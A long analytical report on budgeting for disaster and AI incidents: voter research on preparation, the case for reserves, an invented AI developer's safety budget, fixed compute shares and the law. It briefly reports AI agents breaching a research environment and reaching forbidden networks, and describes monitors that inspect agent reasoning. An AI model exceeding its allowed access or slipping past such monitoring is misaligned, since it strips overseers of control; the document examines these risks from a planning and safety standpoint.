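Politicians have another reason to neglect preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It examined how each county's vote for the president's party changed with the federal money the county had received in the previous three years for disaster relief and for disaster preparation, controlling for disaster damage, the county's previous vote and national swings.

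Disaster relief won votes, but spending on preparation had no measurable effect on them. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. For each dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparation before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments, which were mostly for terrorism.

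Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in spending on preparation over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase saved $49.4 million and cost $6.7 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar. They then assumed that the benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks by about a third each time, because flood defences wear out and money has other uses. Adding up the later benefits gave about $15 per dollar.

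That figure is much less certain than it looks. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar would save less if the government chose the most useful projects first. Still, even $3 per dollar would justify much more preparation.

They tested several reasons for the voters' behaviour. Short memory does not explain it well, because relief in the election year won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Larger preparation projects, which voters might notice more easily, did no better than small ones. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for public work such as clearing debris. Almost all preparation consists of public work, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparation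 that benefited them individually.

There are exceptions in both directions. The US government spent heavily on airport security after September 2001, and travellers could see the results. After Hurricane Katrina, it spent more than $94 billion on the Gulf Coast, but the president's party lost badly in the next two elections, perhaps because voters remembered the slow rescue.

Other researchers doubt that voters are indifferent to preparation. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino in which opposition to preparation came from a lack of information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience with disasters. These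 results may be compatible with the election data, because people can support flood defences without knowing which politician paid for them.

If so, politicians could gain by making preparation visible. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the governing party's vote share rose by 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. Politicians can also act while a disaster is fresh in voters' minds. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians, including many who lived far from the levees due for repair, voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control.

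A company's security team has a similar difficulty, since nobody sees the incidents it prevents. The team can at least report the attempts it blocked and the near misses it found, so that a year without incidents does not look like a year without work.

### The case for holding little

A company may set aside little because it has compared the costs, rather than by mistake. If the invented developer kept $500 million in reserve and earned 4 percentage points a year less on it than in the business, the reserve would cost $20 million a year. That is twice the expected annual loss from the severe incident it would cover. A large cash reserve may also tempt managers to spend it on poor acquisitions.

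Shareholders can spread the risk more cheaply than the company can. Suppose an investor owns a small part of each of 100 companies like the invented developer, with independent risks. If every company held its own $500 million, the reserves would total $50 billion. But the companies would suffer an average of two severe incidents a year, and in more than 99% of years no more than six, costing $3 billion. The investor would rather have the other $47 billion invested, and provide new money to whichever companies need it. However, AI developers are few and use similar methods, so an investor cannot spread their risks nearly as well.

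Raising money after a loss can also be cheap. Suppose selling $500 million of new shares costs 7% in fees, or $35 million. If the chance of needing to do this is 2% a year, the fees average $0.7 million a year, compared with $20 million for the reserve.

The danger is that investors may refuse. If the company would then fail and its owners would lose $3 billion of future profits, the reserve is worth its cost once the chance of a refusal is above one in three:

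0.02 × chance of refusal × $3 billion > $20 million.

A profitable company with a damaged warehouse can be fairly sure of raising money, but an AI developer whose product has just caused a disaster cannot. The developer may be better off with a credit line that the lender cannot cancel because of the incident than with a full reserve or a plan to raise money later.

The case for keeping only a small reserve is therefore strongest when the owners bear the whole loss, the loss is small compared with the company's value, and the company's future profits stay mostly intact after the incident. If the owners set aside too little in those circumstances, they mainly hurt themselves.

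It fails when the loss falls on others. Consider again the developer with $400 million in assets that does $2 billion of harm, and suppose the incident reduces its future profits from $3 billion to $1 billion. No investor would put in the missing $1.6 billion to save a business worth $1 billion. The developer would go bankrupt, and its victims would receive at most 20 cents for each dollar of harm. Because the victims would bear most of the loss, holding so little was cheap for the owners.

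An investor who owns shares across the whole economy might want the developer to be more careful, since some of the harm would fall on other companies in the same portfolio. Most people who would suffer from a large failure of public services, such as patients whose hospital has lost its records, own no such portfolio, so diversification does not help them.

The amount a company must be able to pay for harm to outsiders should therefore depend on the harm it could do, and someone other than its owners has to set that amount. In the example, insurance for the full $2 billion would cost at least $40 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it. If the developer could not afford even the lower premium, it could continue only by leaving part of its costs to other people. A government might still decide that the product's benefits to the public justify this, but it would then be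 subsidising the developer and should count the subsidy as a cost.

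## Drawing up and checking an AI developer's safety and incident-response budget

Until someone outside the company sets a minimum, an AI developer has to decide for itself how much to spend on safety and how much to set aside for incidents. It can list the incidents it might have, estimate the expected annual loss from each, buy the safeguards that save more than they cost, and arrange money for the remaining losses. The invented developer has so far faced only a single $500 million incident, so it needs a more realistic list.

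### Three severe incidents instead of one

Three severe incidents could now happen to the developer: an outage at its data centre, an intrusion by thieves, and an agent incident of a kind that has never happened. Industry equipment records are good enough to give a single frequency for the outage, but for the other two the developer has only ranges. (These figures are invented, like all the others for this developer below.)

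| Source of cost | Yearly chance | Cost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | Every year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Outage (random hazard) | 5% | $40 million | $2 million |
| Intrusion (adversarial threat) | 2% to 10% | $300 million | $6 million to $30 million |
| Agent incident (unprecedented) | 1% to 20% | $500 million | $5 million to $100 million |
| Total | | | $15 million to $134 million |

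After ten years without a severe incident, the trailing average is $2 million, less than a seventh of the low total. The low and high totals differ by $119 million. The chance of an agent incident accounts for $95 million of that difference, and the chance of an intrusion for the other $24 million.

The developer should therefore put most of its research into how its agents behave. If logs of blocked attempts, scored near misses and tests of the barriers narrowed the estimated chance of an agent incident to between 2% and 8%, the total would range from $20 million to $74 million. Narrowing the estimated chance of an intrusion to between 4% and 6% instead would leave a range of $21 million to $122 million. The costs are uncertain too. If an agent incident cost $1 billion, the high total would rise by $100 million.

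The ten quiet years may do little to narrow the range if the developer has run agents on a large scale for only two of them. At a 20% yearly chance of an agent incident, the chance of seeing none is 64% over two years, compared with 11% over ten.

To compare safeguards, it helps to have a single figure for each chance. If every doubling within a range from *a* to *b* is equally plausible, the mean is

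mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

or about 5% for the intrusion and 6% for the agent incident. The expected annual loss is then $49 million. If every percentage point is equally plausible instead, the means are 6% and 10.5%, and the total is about $75 million. The calculations below start from $49 million and return to the full range where it would change a decision.

### What a safeguard is worth

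A safeguard that makes an incident less likely is worth

value = fall in the yearly chance × (cost to the developer + harm to others that it will not pay for)

In the original example, cutting the annual chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1% is worth $5 million a year to the developer. If the incident would also do $1.5 billion of harm to others that they could never recover, the same cut is worth $20 million a year to the developer and those others combined. Any compensation the developer pays is already included in its $500 million loss, so adding it again would count it twice.

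Other safeguards make an incident cheaper, and their value is the yearly chance times the fall in cost. The table applies six measures to the three incidents one after another, so each saving allows for the measures above it:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict agents' network access and passwords | $5 million | Chance of an agent incident falls from 6% to 4% | $10 million |
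| Strengthen defences against intruders | $4 million | Chance of an intrusion falls from 5% to 3% | $6 million |
| Monitor agents and networks | $4 million | Both incidents cost a fifth less | $5.8 million |
| Keep outside investigators and lawyers on call | $0.8 million | Both incidents end five days sooner, at $3 million a day | $1.1 million |
| Employ a response team | $2 million | All three incidents cost a tenth less | $2.4 million |
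| Run a second data-centre site | $3 million | Chance of an outage falls from 5% to 1% | $1.4 million |

The second site costs more than it saves, so the developer should leave it out. The other five measures cost $15.8 million a year and reduce the expected annual loss from $49 million to about $24 million.

But calculating savings in sequence overstates the value of measures early in the list. A fairer test is to ask what the developer would lose by dropping one measure and keeping the rest. By that test, the defences against intruders cost $4 million and save only $4.05 million, because the other measures have already made an intrusion less costly. If even 2% of the thieves they stop moved on to an equally costly target, the defences would cost more than they saved. But if an intrusion also did $100 million of harm to customers that the developer never paid for, the defences would be worth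 their cost even if a third of the thieves moved on.

If restricting the agents' access always cuts the chance of an incident by a third, then with the other measures in place, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of an agent incident is above 4.3%, which is inside the range of 1% to 20%. Counting $1.5 billion of harm to others lowers the break-even chance to 0.8%, which is below the range, so a developer that counts this harm can approve the restriction without agreeing on the probability.

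### Dividing the money between prevention, detection and response

*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards for its most advanced models rely on monitoring, alignment and security measures. In a budget, alignment and security count as prevention. They include extra controls during training to discourage deception and cheating on tasks, isolated networks, and continuous security testing. Monitoring counts as detection. Small models called classifiers flag suspicious activity, and automated investigators then examine the agent's reasoning and actions in the flagged cases.

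OpenAI has disclosed that its new system for this detection adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI will not pass on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The $4 million for monitoring in the table is the same 20%, applied to an assumed $20 million a year of risky agent work by the invented developer.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before analysts see them, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. A developer that copies this may need fewer analysts, but it still needs someone awake at all hours who has the authority to stop a training run. Covering that post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. At $400,000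 each, they cost the $2 million in the table. Between incidents, they can score near misses and run exercises.

#### Surge capacity

No developer keeps enough staff for its worst quarter. It needs surge capacity, meaning help that it can call on quickly but mostly pays for only when it uses it. For a 90-day response, the invented developer estimates:

| Need | Assumption | Cost over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
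| Computing | 2,000 GPUs at $3 an hour | $13 million |
| Investigators | 20 people at $4,000 a day | $7.2 million |
| Lawyers | 15 people at $8,000 a day | $10.8 million |
| Notices | 2 million customers at $2 each | $4 million |
| Total | | $35 million |

A bigger company would need more, and OpenAI's search of its records alone costs over $500,000 a day. The hypothetical developer could cut the cash it needs to about $22 million by taking the GPUs from its own research. This works best if managers have agreed beforehand which jobs to stop. If the incident forces a pause in training, many of the GPUs will already be idle.

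A developer's choice of outside firms may affect how much its insurer pays. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up panels of pre-approved technical firms for AI incidents and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A developer that chooses its own investigators in the first week after an incident might later have to argue with its insurer about their fees. It should agree on the firms with its insurer in advance and include the forensic report in the firms' contracts.

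#### The full budget

A reserve of $50 million would pay for this response for more than four months. In the earlier stress scenario, the developer also lost $180 million of sales during a 60-day closure, which a credit line could cover. The $270 million of legal claims that follow two years later would fall to the upper layers, insurance and capital. At the prices used earlier for reserves and credit, holding the reserve costs $2 million a year and the credit line $0.9 million. The yearly budget is then:

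| Budget line | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | $2 million |
| Prevention: agent restrictions and defences against intruders | $9 million |
| Detection: monitoring | $4 million |
| Standing response staff | $2 million |
| Surge capacity: fees to keep outside firms on call | $0.8 million |
| Reserve and credit line: yearly cost of holding them | $2.9 million |
| Total | $20.7 million |

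This total is about ten times the trailing average, before any insurance premium. The developer also has to make a one-time transfer of $50 million into the reserve, though it still owns that money. The total leaves out the $22 million a year that severe incidents would still cost on average. The developer has to pay for those losses, when they occur, from its reserve, credit, insurance and capital.

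Almost two-thirds of the budget goes on prevention and detection, but other developers should not copy that proportion. At the bottom of the two probability ranges (2% for an intrusion and 1% for an agent incident), neither prevention measure would pay for itself, counting only the developer's own costs. The developer would still need much the same reserve, because its size depends on what an incident costs and hardly at all on how likely it is. Whatever the proportion, the developer should bar managers from spending prevention money on incident response. The Forest Service used its prevention money to fight fires when its firefighting money ran out.

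### Fixed shares of research spending

Several proposals set a fixed share of resources without any of this estimation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI promised the same year that, over four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligent AI.

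If the invented developer spends $300 million a year on research, a third of that is $100 million, while its budget for prevention and detection is $13 million. The two figures differ mostly because the methods count different harms. If the extra $87 million cut the remaining chance of an agent incident from 4% to 2%, it would be worth spending once the total harm exceeded $4.35 billion. That threshold is far above the developer's own loss but far below the harms that worry Bengio and colleagues, such as a large-scale loss of life or an irreversible loss of control over AI.

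A fixed share also has practical advantages. If it applies to every developer, all of them contribute to safety research that any of them can copy. Managers cannot shrink the budget by arguing that an incident is less likely. But the share does not depend on what a developer's agents can access, so two companies with the same research budget would spend the same on safety even if only one let its agents use the internet. Research money also does not pay investigators or replace lost sales after an incident.

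The shares often rest on loose reasoning. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, bases its 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of capital costs as a lower bound. The deadline is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so a score of 205 would mean roughly 150 times as much danger as at GPT-6 Astra's score of 169. It describes this assumption as heavily simplified and offers the 25% figure mainly as a commitment that companies might accept. The figure may be useful for that purpose, but nuclear construction costs are poor evidence of what AI safety needs.

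#### When to spend the share

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the timing. A developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With these shares, the model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The developer may then take a limited amount of service away from customers to pay for more safety research:

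| How the developer spends on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| About 15% throughout | 58% |
| More than a third at first, then less and less | 51% |

Early research does more good because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later. It also takes less computing power away from customers, because the developer's total is growing and even a large share of it is small early on. The 75% starting chance is an assumption, so the levels in the table are not forecasts. Early spending is still better if the starting chance is 25%, which it lowers to 14%.

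The forum post proposes the opposite, a share that rises as models become more capable. Each schedule suits a different kind of spending. Safety research produces knowledge that lasts, so it should come early. Monitoring protects only the work being monitored, so its budget should grow with the amount and danger of that work.

Gan also partly defends a constant share. Ten of the 13 versions of how safety research might work assume that it does not also make models more capable. In those ten, the chosen constant shares came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant shares for a developer that knew the true version in advance. When safety research does speed up capabilities, not knowing this can widen the gap to several points. A developer therefore gains more from finding out whether its safety work speeds up capabilities than from measuring exactly how productive that work is.

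Gan compares taking the money for extra safety work from customers with taking it from capability research. In the baseline, capability research is the cheaper source once it uses more than 64% of computing power, even if customers could use all the computing power it frees at the end of the period. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's computing spending went to uses other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. This suggests that Anthropic should fund extra safety work from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users, so the true research share could be below 64%. The result also depends on how much customers would mind losing service, a value Gan chose rather than measured.

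#### Checking that a developer keeps to its share

A minimum share for safety does little if a developer can relabel ordinary research as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting capability research instead, cutting it from 66% of computing power to 20% in one example. The developer would log every job with its GPU hours, sort the jobs by category, and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. Any work that made models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also made them safer.

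Dean and Larsen list ways to cheat, such as doing the research on computers outside the company or mislabelling it. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In one of their example disclosures, research that does not improve capabilities gets only 4% of computing power. If the 6% means percentage points of all computing power, the error could exceed that whole category, though it would matter much less for a 20% limit on capability research.

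### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* instead gives a range of 6% to 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research, and describes the use as safety monitoring. The two accounts disagree about what Anthropic measured.

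Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If 73% of that went to research and the July week was typical, 6% of the research spending comes to roughly $390 million for the half-year. The true figure could be well below this, because some of the 73% served free users. The estimate also excludes safety researchers' salaries, since it covers only computing.

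None of these disclosures states how much a developer holds for responding to incidents. Outsiders can see Anthropic's total cash, but not how much would still be available after a severe incident. The disclosures also omit the cost of delaying work as a precaution. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. That delay may have cost more than many of the company's safeguards without appearing in any safety budget.

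### Checking the budget

Planners usually check a forecast by backtesting, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. For severe incidents this takes far too long. It takes about 148 years for an event with a 2% yearly chance to have a 95% chance of happening at least once. A budget that assumes a 2% chance and one that assumes no chance could therefore look equally accurate for decades.

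Planners can still backtest the rates of the more frequent events behind the estimate. In the earlier event tree, agents reached a forbidden network four times a year. If they reached it nine times next year, the estimate of four would probably be too low, because a true rate of four would produce nine or more in only about 2% of years. The same check works for the number of ordinary incidents, the share of test attacks that succeed and the time staff take to answer an alert.

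#### Stress tests

A stress test should show where each dollar would come from and when. The invented developer has arranged $230 million for the months after an incident, and the table assumes it has no other free cash:

| Case | Needed within months | Available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent incident, 60-day closure | $230 million | $230 million | $0 |
| The same, but the lender refuses to pay | $230 million | $50 million | $180 million |
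| Agent incident, 120-day closure | $410 million | $230 million | $180 million |
| 60-day closure and an intrusion in the same year | $330 million | $230 million | $100 million |

The developer sized its credit line to fit the first case, so that case only just passes. The result in the second case depends heavily on one clause in the credit agreement. The fourth case would occur about once in 330 years if its two incidents were independent, with annual probabilities of 5% and 6%. But thieves may well attack while the security team is busy with the agents, so the planner should not dismiss this case.

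#### Response exercises

A response exercise tests the people and contracts. The developer can send on-call staff an unannounced, realistic false alert and measure how long someone with authority takes to stop the agents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the evaluation continue, which is a reason to test the decision to stop as well as the alarm.

The exercise should also include a real search of old logs, a call to each outside firm and a draft notice to a sample of customers. The results can go straight into the budget. If the invented developer's team needs ten days to search one month of logs, a full year will take 120 days instead of 90, and the response will cost about $45 million instead of $35 million. The $50 million reserve would still cover it, with only about $5 million left.

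#### When to reset the estimates

A yearly review is too slow for this industry. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). A developer should review its estimates at least every quarter, and also whenever a model passes a capability trigger, agents gain access to new systems, a serious near miss occurs, another developer has a severe incident, or a lender or insurer changes its terms.

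The developer should also decide beforehand how much one incident will change its estimate. If the invented developer gives its 6% estimate the same weight as 20 years of data, a year without an agent incident lowers the estimate to 5.7% and a year with one raises it to 10.5%. But if investigators find a cause the developer had never considered, it should redo the estimate from scratch.

#### Signs of a bad budget

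Some faults are visible without redoing the calculation:

- The budget contains nothing for incidents that have not happened yet.
- It gives a single expected loss, with no range and no mention of which assumption matters most.
- The probability fell in a year when managers needed savings, and nobody can point to new evidence.
- The reserve is an accounting entry, or consists of cash that the company has also promised to its computing suppliers.
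- The same GPUs appear as research capacity and as surge capacity, with no list of the jobs that would stop.
- The planner added up the savings from each safeguard as if the others did not exist. (If the total saving is larger than the original expected loss, this has certainly happened.)
- Everything goes to prevention, so the plan works only if prevention never fails.

A low total doesn't necessarily mean that a budget is inadequate. A developer may need only a small budget if its agents have access to very few systems and it holds no customer data. A large budget may still be inadequate if it consists mostly of research that the company would have done anyway.

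### Whether the law requires developers to set money aside

The main current laws on AI incidents, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, require developers to plan for incidents and report them, but neither appears to require insurance, a reserve or a minimum level of assets to cover one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to a funding requirement, because it calls for adequate staff, money and computing power for risk management, but it doesn't specify an amount.

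The US federal government asks for less. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times. It calls on developers of advanced AI to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Robinson told the newspaper that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

Company law can give directors more freedom to spend on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This makes it easier for its directors to defend a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders, but it does not require them to set aside any particular sum.

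Laws can still create costs that a developer has to plan for. A 15-day reporting deadline is hard to meet without investigators on call, and US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Courts can award damages whether or not the company has saved for them. The fines for failing to report are a poor guide to how large a reserve to hold, since SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, a fiftieth of the invented developer's reserve.

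Disclosure may be the easiest duty to add. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers first publish their computing shares in the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement carries more liability. Developers could report their incident reserves in the same way, stating how much cash and credit would remain available after a severe incident and what else that money is committed to.
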